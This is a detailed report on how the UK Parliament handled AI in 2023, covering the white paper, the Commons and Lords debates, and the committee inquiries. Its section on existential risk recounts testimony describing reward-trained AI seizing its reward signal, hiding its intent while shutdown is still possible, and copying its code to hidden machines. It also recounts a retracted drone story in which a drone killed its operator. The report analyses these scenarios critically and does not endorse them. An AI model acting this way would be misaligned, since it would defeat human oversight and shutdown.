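# Artificial intelligence in the UK Parliament in 2023, from ChatGPT to the Bletchley Park summit

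## ChatGPT reaches Parliament, and the March white paper

During 2023 the UK Parliament began to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a subject in its own right. MPs and members of the House of Lords had raised it for years, usually in passing, in debates about health, defence or industry. Now they held whole debates on it, questioned technology companies in committee and pressed ministers for a law. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its policy in March in a white paper, a document setting out policy proposals. Ministers declined to legislate straight away, and in November they hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

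ChatGPT had reached the House of Commons earlier, on 20 December 2022, in the debate before the Christmas recess, when MPs may raise almost anything. Luke Evans, the Conservative MP for Bosworth, read out a speech that ChatGPT had written, three weeks after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot. He had asked it for a Churchillian speech on the past twelve months, according to Parallel Parliament's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022), a copy of the official text. The speech praised the furlough scheme and the Brexit settlement and quoted Winston Churchill. Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, interrupted to ask whether Evans or an AI had written it. ChatGPT's text sounded like a speech but described the year poorly, since furlough had ended in 2021 and Britain had left the European Union in January 2020.

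Evans then asked for a regulator for algorithms and AI that would work alongside the developers, as the medicines regulator had done with vaccines. Brennan followed with his own AI-written speech, about music, and attacked a government plan that would have let technology companies mine songs and other works without permission or a licence. When the white paper came out three months later, ministers had ruled out a new regulator and put copyright outside the paper's scope.

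### How Parliament records its work

Hansard, the official report of what members say in the two Houses, preserves both speeches. Hansard (2023) for 13 June, an ordinary Tuesday, has sections for the Commons chamber, Westminster Hall (a second debating room for MPs), written statements, petitions and the committees that examine bills. A ministerial statement is an announcement to Parliament, and members can question the minister afterwards only if it is oral rather than written.

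Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs or peers that take evidence and write reports. They publish their evidence separately from Hansard, so a search of Hansard alone misses most of what experts told Parliament in 2023. One example is *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the transcript of the Science and Technology Committee's hearing on 22 February with witnesses from Google, BT and Microsoft. The government replies to a committee's report but need not accept its recommendations.

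Members outside the government have two other relevant tools. Any MP or peer who is not a minister can bring a private member's bill, though such bills seldom become law without government support. Members can also take part in a general debate, which does not change the law. According to UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), the purpose of a general debate is to "draw the government's attention to concerns".

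### Measuring the surge

Members talked about AI more in 2023 than in 2022. The size of the increase depends on the count, and the two figures that look most useful are inconsistent with each other.

The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, by Ajda Pretnar Žagar, a researcher at the University of Ljubljana, uses two sets of speeches. For the first, she took a ready-made collection of parliamentary speeches from 2015 to 21 July 2022 and kept the 1,025 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". More than 250 of them were from 2018, when a Lords select committee reported on AI and the government agreed a £1 billion "sector deal" with the industry. Politicians also used the term as a catchphrase that year, in lists of exciting technologies. To cover later debates, she then collected by hand from Hansard all the debates with AI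 in the title between 1 December 2022 and 17 April 2024, which gave her 501 speeches from 40 debates.

The two counts use different criteria, so their annual rates, roughly 135 speeches in the first and roughly 360 in the second, can't show whether AI was discussed more often. The first count includes any speech that mentions AI even once, such as in a debate on farming. The second selects debates by title, so it includes every contribution to an AI debate, however slight, and leaves out speeches on AI in other debates. For example, Evans's speech was entirely about AI and falls within the second count's dates, but it is left out because the debate was titled "Christmas Adjournment". Neither count covers the autumn of 2022.

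Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) provides a better comparison. Each year its researchers search the records of about eighty parliaments for the phrase "artificial intelligence". HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) lists 146 mentions in the UK for 2022, behind Spain and Canada. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists 405 for 2023, the most of any country, ahead of the United States with 240 and Australia with 227. The UK count grew to about 2.8 times its 2022 level, while the total for all the countries rose by about three quarters, from 1,247 to 2,175.

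The two editions' counts are similar enough to compare. The later edition lists 1,490 British mentions for 2016 to 2023. Subtracting the 405 for 2023 leaves 1,085, close to the earlier edition's 1,092 for the same seven years. Those years averaged about 156 mentions each. The 2022 count was slightly below that average, so mentions jumped in 2023 without a steady climb beforehand. The totals don't show whether 2023 also exceeded 2018.

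The ratio is more reliable than the raw number. A search for the full phrase misses members who said only "AI" or "ChatGPT", and the researchers describe what they counted in one place as mentions and in another as proceedings that contain mentions. World totals also change between editions. Stanford HAI's later *Policy and Governance* lists 1,557 mentions for 2023 across 75 countries, compared with the 2,175 first published for 80.

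Pretnar Žagar's grouping of the sentences by topic shows more about their content than her totals do. The later set contained a cluster about the risks of AI that the earlier set lacked. Health and data protection were prominent in both.

### The white paper of 29 March 2023

The government began work on its AI policy well before ChatGPT was released, publishing a ten-year AI strategy in 2021 and an outline of its regulatory plans in 2022. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, brought the finished proposals to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Donelan (2023) described AI as one of the government's "five technologies of tomorrow" in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*.

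The central proposal of the UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In her foreword, Donelan notes that a chatbot used to summarise a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot used to give medical advice. The distinction matters most for foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, which developers train on vast amounts of data and other firms can adapt to many tasks. On this reasoning, the regulator that already oversees a use should handle its risks.

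Ministers also avoided a fixed technical definition of AI because, they said, none is widely agreed. They defined it by two traits that make it difficult to regulate. AI systems are adaptive, because they learn from data in ways that can make their results hard to explain, and autonomous, because they can act without a person directing each step.

Five principles were to guide regulators in every sector. The names are the government's:

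- **Safety, security and robustness**: systems should work reliably and resist attack.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability**: people should be able to learn when an organisation is using AI and, to a suitable degree, how it reaches its results.
- **Fairness**: systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- **Accountability and governance**: someone identifiable should answer for the system.
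- **Contestability and redress**: a person whom a decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

Existing regulators would apply these principles, each in its own field. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), for instance, had published a plan in 2022 for software and AI in medical devices. The government ruled out a new AI regulator, but it accepted that separate regulators would need help to stay consistent and promised central support functions, run at first from within government. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, assess risks across the economy, scan for new developments and gaps, support "sandboxes" where firms test products under regulators' supervision, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those abroad.

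None of this had legal force. The government held off legislating because it believed that new "rigid and onerous legislative requirements on businesses could hold back AI innovation" and that a statute would make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed. Both reasons reflected an economic ambition. Ministers ranked the UK third in the world for AI research and development, wanted to attract companies from overseas, and presented leaving the European Union as freedom to design their own rules.

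After an initial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to legislate to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the five principles. It would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without one. The duty would fall on regulators, not on the companies that build or use AI. In the meantime, each regulator would decide how to apply the principles.

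The white paper is more open about gaps in the law than its critics tended to acknowledge. It lists statutes that already applied to AI, including the Equality Act 2010, data protection law and product safety law, but concedes that some risks fall between regulators. It says it is unclear whether consumer law would properly protect buyers of AI products, or whether tort law would fill the gap. It adds that some regulators had little AI expertise. It also uses a fictional company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, to show how hard a well-meaning firm might find it to work out which rules governed an algorithm that sets premiums.

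Given that admission, the remedy looks weak. Principles and coordination can help where regulators' remits overlap or where a firm cannot tell whose rules apply, which businesses had complained about. They help much less where no regulator has the power to act, because non-statutory principles give regulators no new powers. The government was betting that most problems would come from confusion about the rules rather than gaps in regulators' powers, and that its monitoring would catch those gaps in time.

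### The Commons debate of 29 June

MPs debated that approach three months later. Matt Warman, a Conservative backbencher who had been responsible for part of AI policy as a minister, secured a general debate from the Backbench Business Committee, which allots debating time to MPs outside the government. Opening it on 29 June, he said it was extraordinary that "we have not previously had a general debate" on the issue of the age (Hansard 2023).

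The remark is true only if "we" means the Commons and "general debate" means that specific type of debate. The Lords had debated AI in 2018, after their select committee reported, and again in May 2022. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, had spoken about AI regulation in the Commons chamber only five weeks earlier, as the transcript in StreetGuide's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023) shows. He spoke in an adjournment debate, a short slot at the end of the day in which one member raises a subject and a minister answers.

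Warman broadly backed the government. He argued that existing law already covered most of the problems. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether or not software helped, and Parliament should not spend time "reinventing the wheel". It should look for loopholes instead. His model was Parliament's response to upskirting, the taking of photographs under someone's clothing. Voyeurism was already illegal, but new technology had opened a gap in the law, and Parliament had closed it. He wanted broad principles, since legislators who chased each new application would be playing an "endless game of whack-a-mole".

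Warman's most interesting example slightly weakens his own argument. Warehouse companies collect data on their workers' temperature and movements, and he said a company might easily infer from it that a worker was pregnant. It would be illegal to discriminate against her, but it is legal to gather the data. Warman did not want to ban the collection and settled for a middle ground he did not specify. But a worker who never learns of the inference can hardly bring a claim, however good the law is. Warman recognised this. He spoke of a dangerous "information asymmetry" between companies and individuals, and returned several times to transparency as the answer. The white paper included a principle of transparency but put no duty on employers to observe it.

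Dawn Butler, the Labour MP for Brent Central and a former computer programmer, had started out close to Warman's position. She told the House that she had at first thought it reasonable to extend existing legislation, but that evidence she heard on the select committee then inquiring into AI governance had changed her mind. "We need new, legally binding regulations," she said. She also wanted a digital Bill of Rights that would outlaw the most dangerous uses of AI and ensure people were told when they were looking at AI-generated material or when a system was scanning their faces. As an example of the kind of gap Warman had asked for, she said that nobody in the chamber would have legal recourse if someone cloned their voice. She also accused ministers of weakening the law they were relying on, because a data protection bill then before Parliament would narrow the definition of personal data.

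An exchange on police facial recognition showed how hard it can be to establish the facts that existing law depends on. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of Butler's committee, cited a study for the Metropolitan Police, which he said had found no evidence of racial bias. He added that the researchers had compared the system's outputs but had not seen its proprietary algorithm. Butler replied that the force's own report did show bias, particularly in identifying black and Asian women. Clark accepted that the question needed a close look, according to the copy of the debate in StreetGuide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

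The parties did not divide cleanly over legislation. Clark praised the plan to start from sector regulators, citing the MHRA's long experience of clinical trials, but warned that there was "not much time" to regulate. Jones, who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, said that the government's role in this debate lay less in law than in public services, welfare and training for workers who might lose their jobs. One of the sharper criticisms of the white paper came from the government's own side. Jo Gideon, the Conservative MP for Stoke-on-Trent Central, pointed out that it placed no new obligation on public bodies to disclose their use of AI, meet standards of accuracy or provide redress. She cited the Netherlands, where a tax authority's AI tool wrongly flagged innocent families for childcare benefit fraud and officials told the victims that they could not access the inputs behind the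 decisions.

Alex Davies-Jones, winding up for Labour, made the same three complaints as Gideon in almost the same words, which suggests that both had read the same briefing. She added that the white paper was "out of date just months after being published". She first cited a sentence about the health service from Donelan's foreword, but a ministerial flourish like this is weak evidence that a policy is out of date. Her argument about foundation models was better. She said that calls to regulate them directly were growing, that the government's consultations and road maps would take up to two years, and that the "test and learn" approach amounted to "hurt first, fix later". She asked what assessment the minister had made of regulating the models now.

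Paul Scully, the junior minister for technology, answered that "it is the flexibility that keeps it up to date". He said that because the framework focused on outcomes, regulators could apply it to unforeseen risks, and the central functions would watch for them. He added that the government had engaged with more than 130 organisations "last year", and that developers, business users and funders had praised the approach.

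Hansard records no direct answer from Scully on foundation models, only a reference to the coming summit, which would consider "frontier systems". The industry support he cited dated from 2022. ChatGPT, which had prompted the debate, appeared in the last weeks of that year, so most of those conversations probably took place before its release. He and Davies-Jones were partly talking past each other on flexibility. Scully was right that a framework without fixed rules cannot become outdated in the way a statute can. But Davies-Jones and Butler objected that it gave people harmed by a decision nothing to enforce, and flexibility does not address that objection. The House agreed without a vote to the motion that it had considered artificial intelligence.

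## How existential risk and frontier AI entered the record

On 25 January 2023, five months before the June debate, Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, told MPs that AI could kill everyone. He was speaking at the first public hearing of the Commons inquiry into AI governance. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning and co-founder of the AI company Mind Foundry, gave evidence with him by video link. According to the Science and Technology Committee's transcript, the Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked about the risks to people who encounter AI in everyday life. Cohen replied that "superhuman" AI, meaning systems better than people at almost any task, posed a different class of risk.

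### The dog, the bear and the reward

Cohen began with the example of a dog trained with treats. The dog learns to do whatever leads to treats, so if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself without doing what its owner wants. He then imagined someone trying the same method on a bear in the woods. The bear would probably take the bag of treats by force, because it can overpower its trainer.

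Developers train AI for long-term tasks in broadly the same way, Cohen said. The system acts, receives a signal that scores the result, and adjusts to score higher. While people control the signal, the system can score well only by doing what they ask. But a system able to gain power in the world could instead take over the signal, he said. It could do so without malfunctioning or hating anyone, because this is "what its algorithm tells it to do". It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping control of the signal, leaving none for human beings.

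If Cohen is right, good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence that a strong one will behave well, because the two face different options. Choosing better goals would not solve the problem either. Osborne had told the committee about a dog in Paris in 1908 that earned a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. He used the story to show that AI pursues the goals people state, not the ones they mean. The dog's owner could have fixed that by rewarding something else, but Cohen's bear takes the bag whatever the trainer meant to reward.

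Cohen's argument depended mainly on the assumption that a system trained on rewards would pursue the reward itself, "monomaniacally", and not the tasks that had earned it. Nobody on the committee questioned this. But a dog rewarded for fetching can come to enjoy fetching itself. Whether a powerful AI would also come to value its tasks depends on how machines learn, and examples from animals can't settle that.

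Crouch took Cohen to mean that nothing could be done, and said "Thank goodness" when he corrected her. He was worried only about "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world", which learn how the world responds to actions and use that knowledge to plan far ahead. The ban would not cover systems that only make predictions. It would also exempt systems that imitate people, since an imitation would be no more likely to take over the world than the person it copied. Lawmakers could judge a system by the design of the algorithm that produced it, without having to read the finished model's reasoning. They would also not have to agree on a definition of AI, which Cohen called the wrong concept.

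Cohen wanted to forbid certain designs whatever their use, which is close to the opposite of the white paper's focus on uses. Under the white paper's approach, a medicines regulator would have no reason to examine a planning agent until someone brought it into medicine. But Cohen's line between prediction and planning is hard to draw in practice. OpenAI had already combined training methods in ChatGPT, first training the model to predict text and then adjusting it with rewards based on people's ratings.

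### Pulling the plug

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired the all-party parliamentary group on AI, asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen agreed that this was currently possible. But he said a system much smarter than people would presumably avoid raising suspicion while people could still shut it down, and might start by copying its code to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this unrealistic and asked not to go down "that rabbit hole", and he did not say which part of the answer he thought was wrong.

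Katherine Fletcher, another Conservative, suggested writing AI's dependence on electricity and maintenance into its instructions, so that it knows it is "beholden to a higher master". Cohen doubted that anyone could craft such a rule. He said a sufficiently advanced system would recognise that a power failure threatened its goals and would start to be concerned about it. That sounds like more of a reason for the system to secure its power supply than to obey whoever controls that supply.

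Aaron Bell, also a Conservative, said the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in the written evidence reminded him of the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, might accidentally end the universe. Cohen accepted that the two worries look alike at first glance, but said that academics had found no cause for concern when they looked more closely at CERN, while their concern about AI remained after the same scrutiny. He said it was difficult to accept that machines could become as good at "outfoxing us geopolitically" as they were at simple games.

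Osborne had already given MPs a reason to doubt that. Games suit AI unusually well, because the rules are explicit, data is plentiful and the whole board is usually in view. Cohen pointed to human beings, who understand the messy world, and compared the sceptics to people who had denied that heavy machines could fly "while birds were flying around them". That is a good argument that superhuman AI is possible, but it does not show that existing methods lead there. The CERN physicists also had evidence of safety that AI researchers lack, because high-energy particle collisions happen in nature all the time without destroying the universe.

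Osborne nevertheless endorsed everything Cohen had said. He had spent part of the morning describing the limits of AI, telling MPs that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a sticking plaster. But he said that AI was an attempt to bottle whatever had let humans change the face of the earth, and that if it succeeded, it would be as dangerous to us as we had been to the dodo. He most wanted to control the arms race, both between the United States and China and between technology companies.

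Bell asked how rules could work when they would have to be global and nobody would be obliged to obey them. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars that was labelled "geopolitical dominance" but killed everyone. If every country understood that, he said, none would race to press it. Osborne took some hope from the control of nuclear weapons. But a government would find the choice harder if it put the danger at a few per cent, instead of being certain of it, and thought its rival was already on the way to Mars. Osborne's account of the arms race is closer to that case.

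Neither witness would give a date for superhuman AI. Cohen saw a small chance that it would come within five years and a chance that it would not come for another 60.

### From the committee room to the chambers

Bell's question is the earliest use of "existential risk" found in Parliament's 2023 record on AI, and he was quoting the witnesses. It is unlikely to be Parliament's first use of the term, because Lord Ravensdale, who opened the main Lords debate on the subject in July, said that questions of existential risk had "resurfaced".

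The earliest use of "frontier" found for this report is in a written answer. On 9 May a peer asked what assessment the government had made of concerns from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and from employees of Google and Microsoft that companies were introducing AI before anyone could fully assess the risks. In his reply of 22 May, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Viscount Camrose, a technology minister in the Lords, said that he had met Hinton that month with Chloe Smith, the Secretary of State covering Michelle Donelan's maternity leave. On emerging risks, he pointed to the white paper's central functions and said the government would go on consulting a range of people, "including frontier researchers from industry". He did not say whether the government thought Hinton was right.

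In the Commons on 29 June, Alex Davies-Jones, speaking for Labour, referred to risks "from the immediate to the existential". This was the only use of "existential" in the debate, and she went straight back to the white paper's delays. Paul Scully, replying for the government, spoke of "frontier systems". Just over five weeks earlier, ministers had applied "frontier" to researchers; now they applied it to what those researchers built. Scully did not define the term, which let a minister refer to the most advanced systems without saying how dangerous they were.

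Matt Warman, who opened that debate, told MPs about a supposed experiment in which a drone earned points for destroying targets. When its human controller forbade a strike, it killed the controller, and when it was ordered not to do that, it attacked the control tower. Warman then said that the experiment had never happened and that the American colonel behind the story had misspoken. His point was that some MPs might have believed the story a few seconds earlier.

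Greg Clark, who had chaired the January hearing, cited the drone as an example of fiction in a debate that he said needed "cool, analytical heads". According to StreetGuide's copy of the debate, he objected to recent talk of AI killing many people within a couple of years. He said much of this was "in advance of any known pathway" and asked for concrete proposals. He had heard one in January, when Cohen described a pathway to disaster and named the kind of algorithm he would ban. Clark may have meant that nobody knew how to build a superhuman system, which was true. But when he then listed about ten challenges for the government, from bias to copyright, he did not include loss of control.

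### The Lords debate of 24 July

Hansard (2023) lists 28 speakers in the Lords debate on advanced AI, and ten of them used the word "existential", though not always about extinction. Ravensdale, an engineer and crossbencher (a peer outside the political parties), focused on the worst outcomes, using reasoning that the economist Martin Weitzman had applied to climate change. On this reasoning, a government that plans only for the most likely outcome will spend too little if there is a small chance of something far worse. If the damage grows faster than its probability shrinks, rare disasters make up most of the expected loss. Ravensdale thought superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every area, might be such a case, and that the state should invest in research and regulation accordingly.

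His argument works even if catastrophe is unlikely, but it needs some reason to think the probability is more than negligible. Otherwise it would justify heavy spending on any imaginable disaster, including Bell's particle accelerator. Ravensdale gave the example of the Aztecs, who saw the sails of Hernán Cortés in 1519 and soon lost their empire. The example shows how suddenly a society can meet a threat it has never imagined, but it is little evidence of how likely AI is to be one. Cortés also owed much of his victory to smallpox and local allies. Cohen's account of rewards, whatever its gaps, at least describes how the disaster would come about.

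Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, used his five minutes to speak about "the possible extinction of humanity". He argued mostly from authority. He said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, thought AI might be able to disempower humanity within five to twenty years. Leaders of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had joined senior academics in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He added that two decades of work had produced no agreed way to control such systems, and asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing.

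Aircraft engineers can base such a figure on tests and past accidents, while AI researchers have to rely on judgment. Lord St John of Bletso, a crossbencher, quoted a more alarming figure, that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that failure to control AI would drive humans extinct. He had heard it on a podcast the day before and did not share the alarm. But a passenger doesn't need an exact figure to decide not to fly. The bigger problem with the comparison is that one passenger's refusal doesn't stop the flight. Lord Skidelsky, another crossbencher, observed that no state has an incentive to stop funding AI that promises a military advantage.

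Fairfax also dismissed the doubters as people protecting their commercial interests, though company leaders with interests of their own had signed the warning. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, was suspicious of both the industry's rosy promises and the "doom-saying". She said it was convenient for the "big tech bros" that so few people understood what was going on.

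Stowell did not want "scaremongering about the future" to distract from present risks and opportunities. Her committee's new inquiry into large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, would look three years ahead. That is a sensible period for judging whether regulators are ready, but it leaves out most of the danger Cohen described, since he gave superhuman AI only a small chance of arriving within five years. Stowell did take the problem of control seriously, and warned of powerful companies "releasing technologies they cannot control".

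The Labour peer Lord Giddens, a sociologist, did not wholly agree with Hinton that AI threatened humanity's existence. He argued that science depends on social institutions that machines cannot simply replace, and he expected people and intelligent machines to merge gradually. His argument about institutions is a reason to doubt that AI could run a civilisation by itself, but it is less reassuring about whether AI could wreck one, since that might take much less.

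Lord Rees of Ludlow, the Astronomer Royal, offered the most substantial alternative to Cohen's argument. He thought that talk of extinction might be scaremongering, but that misuse or malfunction of AI could do harm on the scale of a pandemic. He worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about dependence on connected networks. If they failed and brought down the electricity grid, satellite navigation or the internet, the breakdown could spread around the world. Rees's concern would stand even if Cohen's argument were refuted, because it does not depend on a machine that plans or wants anything. Cohen's remedy would not prevent such a breakdown, because ordinary software can also cause one. Rees wanted developers to test new algorithms thoroughly before wide release, as drug developers test drugs.

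Camrose, replying for the government, included superintelligence "putting humanity in danger" among risks that might be hard to measure. He said ministers should consider such risks carefully and address them "where appropriate". He also said the central functions would let the government monitor and respond to AI risks, "including existential risks, as raised by my noble friend Lord Fairfax". He acknowledged the pioneers' warnings, "however uncertain they may be".

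The central functions were the ones he had cited in May when asked about Hinton, but he now said they also covered existential risk. The government had also put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose chair, Ian Hogarth, would report to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. It was also planning the summit, which would deal with safety "at the frontier of this technology". A minister had now accepted in the chamber that existential risk was the government's business, but he had not said how likely he thought it was or what officials would do if their monitoring found it.

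### Two predictions in the light of 2026

Fairfax also said that Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, saw a "50:50 chance" that by 2025 neural networks would understand that they were machines and how their actions affected the world, and would design, code and distribute all but the most complex apps on their own.

The original predictions are in Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), which gave more than 50% credence to a list of about ten achievements by the end of 2025, including these two, and specified "human-level" awareness. A reader asked whether the odds applied to each item or to the whole list, but no answer appears. Ngo also expected the best humans to remain better than AI at writing novels, carrying out plans over several days and making scientific breakthroughs. He expected AI systems to still be unable to copy themselves out of secure servers, which was the first thing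 Cohen had imagined a plotting AI doing. Fairfax mentioned none of that, but he did mention that Ngo worked for OpenAI, although Ngo had noted that the predictions drew on no inside information from the company.

The forecast about apps came true. By the end of 2025, coding agents on general sale could build and publish a simple app from a written description. The forecast about awareness is harder to score. Models could describe what they were and sometimes recognised that researchers were testing them, but whether that counts as human-level depends on the test.

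Robin Millar, the Conservative MP for Aberconwy, made the other prediction in the June debate. He said that AI gets its speed by running many calculations at once on many processors, and that the gains from better optimisation had shrunk sharply by the late 2010s. He argued that a tenfold increase in output would therefore take roughly ten times the hardware, at enormous expense, and so "we cannot be suddenly blindsided" by a malevolent global intelligence. He added that AI could have no motivation of its own.

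Cohen's argument assumes only that a system does what its training rewards, so the system need not be malevolent or develop motives of its own. Millar's point about cost doesn't rule out rapid progress, because companies can pay. Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, told the Lords in July that OpenAI's GPT-2 model had 1.3 billion more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, than its predecessor, and that GPT-3 added another 173 billion in a single year. That jump came after the slowdown Millar described.

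The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the group's own very fast scenario. This counts against one fast forecast, but it covers a single year and does not test whether hardware limits progress. No hostile superintelligence has appeared since Millar spoke, but he expected none, and Cohen also thought one unlikely this soon.

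Software is the larger gap in Millar's case. In the discussion below Ngo's post, one reader argued that once AI could do part of AI research, progress would speed up, and each advance would bring the next one sooner. Ngo's rough guess was steadier, with the length of task that AI could handle growing tenfold every year and a half. A later comment reported that task lengths were growing, and that the growth was plausibly accelerating. Such an advance could come from better methods on the same machines, and no one could foresee it from Millar's sums about processors.

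## Two committee inquiries: AI governance and AI in weapons

Michael Cohen gave his warning in January 2023 to an inquiry by the Commons Science and Technology Committee, chaired by Greg Clark. The committee had opened the inquiry on 20 October 2022 to study how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate it, and what the government proposed. Written evidence was due by 25 November, according to the committee's page on the inquiry, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee added "Innovation" to its name in 2023, after the government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

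A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons the same year. The MPs had asked ministers for a law on AI governance, and the peers asked them to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. Ministers turned down both requests.

### What the MPs heard

By the summer of 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Clark, had questioned 24 witnesses and published more than 100 written submissions. It published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August. ChatGPT wrote the report's first paragraph in response to a request for a 100-word introduction. The members thought the paragraph captured some of their themes but was not yet a perfect substitute for an introduction written in the usual way.

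Some of the evidence helps to explain the June argument between Clark and Dawn Butler over police facial recognition. The software scores how closely a passer-by's face matches a picture on a watchlist, and the police choose the threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the Metropolitan Police's system, said that it began to show bias against black people at low thresholds, but he believed the force didn't use thresholds that low. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, said that the bias appeared below 0.6 and that police documents showed the force had often used lower thresholds, down to 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. Clark and Butler could therefore read the same study in opposite ways. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police reported four correct alerts and no false ones from six deployments in 2023, but four alerts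 are far too few to show whether the system is biased.

Witnesses also disagreed about whether AI systems must be explainable. One law firm wrote in its submission that the better a system performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, called it "a counsel of despair" to accept that future systems would be black boxes. Medical researchers in Birmingham pointed out that parts of medicine are already fairly opaque, and said that explanations should not be an absolute requirement for a tool that has proved safe and effective.

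From this evidence the committee drew up twelve challenges for anyone governing AI:

1. **Bias**: AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable.
2. **Privacy**: AI can identify people and use their personal information in ways the public does not want.
3. **Misrepresentation**: people can use AI to fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character.
4. **Access to data**: the most powerful AI needs very large datasets, which few organisations hold.
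5. **Access to compute**: powerful AI also needs computing power that few organisations can get.
6. **Black box**: some systems cannot explain why they produce a result.
7. **Open source**: open code may help transparency and innovation, while private code may concentrate the market but make harms easier to regulate.
8. **Intellectual property and copyright**: some AI draws on other people's work, and policy must establish and enforce their rights.
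9. **Liability**: policy must settle whether developers or providers answer for harm that others do with their AI.
10. **Employment**: AI will disrupt jobs, and governments must anticipate and manage the disruption.
11. **International coordination**: AI is a global technology, so countries must develop the rules for it together.
12. **Existential**: some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and if it might be, governance must protect national security.

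The committee wanted the government to say how it would address each challenge. It offered few solutions itself and conceded that the best responses were not always obvious yet. In February 2023, ministers had already withdrawn the copyright plan that Kevin Brennan attacked in the Christmas debate, and officials began drafting a voluntary code with the technology and creative industries instead.

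### The existential challenge

Clark left loss of control out of the challenges he listed for the Commons on 29 June. Less than three weeks later, his committee agreed a report that included existential risk as the last of its challenges.

The members mostly set out other people's opinions. Ian Hogarth of the Foundation Model Taskforce had written of a "God-like AI" that might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, who advised the government on AI, had said that within two years models could be dangerous enough to "kill many humans, not all humans". This is probably the kind of talk Clark had complained about in June. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, objected that a focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, left no room for rational discussion of other outcomes. The white paper, on a page that ministers rarely quoted,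 described the existential risks from such systems as "high impact but low probability".

None of this helps a reader decide who is right. The committee quoted Cohen's button on Mars but left out his argument about rewards and the designs he wanted to ban, the parts members could have tested. Elsewhere they wrote that nobody should see AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". If they are right, little of the danger Cohen described remains, but the sentence treats three different abilities as one, and his argument is about machines that plan, whether or not they are sentient.

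The reference to national security also fits some dangers better than others. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, had suggested that AI could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons, cause a conflict to escalate by accident or undermine nuclear deterrence. Security officials have long experience of such threats, but much less experience of supervising a company that trains a powerful system for ordinary commercial reasons and then loses control of it.

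The committee also did not support a pause in developing the most advanced models, because it doubted that anyone could enforce one. It said that governments could not responsibly ignore AI leaders who asked for regulation, but that leading companies sometimes use regulation to keep out rivals.

### Why the committee wanted a bill

The committee's argument for a law was largely about timing. Ministers already expected to legislate at some point for the white paper's duty of due regard. The session of Parliament due to open with the King's Speech in November would be the last before a general election. If the government did not legislate then, the committee thought legislation was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By that time the European Union's AI Act, still under negotiation, might have become the standard that companies followed everywhere and be hard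 to displace. The committee therefore asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the new session.

Rishi Sunak had already told MPs on 4 July that the first steps were to get access to the models and evaluate their safety, and that the government could probably do much of that without legislation.

The calendar was a good reason to start early, but it didn't settle what the bill should do. A duty on regulators alone would do little about concentrated computing power or existential risk, and it is hard to see how it would compete with the EU's Act as a model for other countries. The committee seems to have recognised that more might be necessary, since it asked the government to check whether any regulators lacked the powers to enforce the principles, and to say what work it had done on the contents of a bill.

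### Donelan's answer, and a change of government

The government published its reply on 16 November, after a King's Speech that included no AI bill. Ministers said they were setting up a central AI risk function, according to *AI Governance Update*, a summary by the law firm Bristows. The Science and Technology Committee's timeline also lists a letter from Clark to Donelan on 10 November and her answer on 24 November.

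Donelan gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December (*Oral evidence*, 2023). She confirmed that there would be no bill that session. She said that legislation took about a year on average and the next set of models would arrive within six months, whereas the government's new AI Safety Institute could already evaluate them. She did not want to "rush to legislate" before anyone fully understood the risks, though she accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

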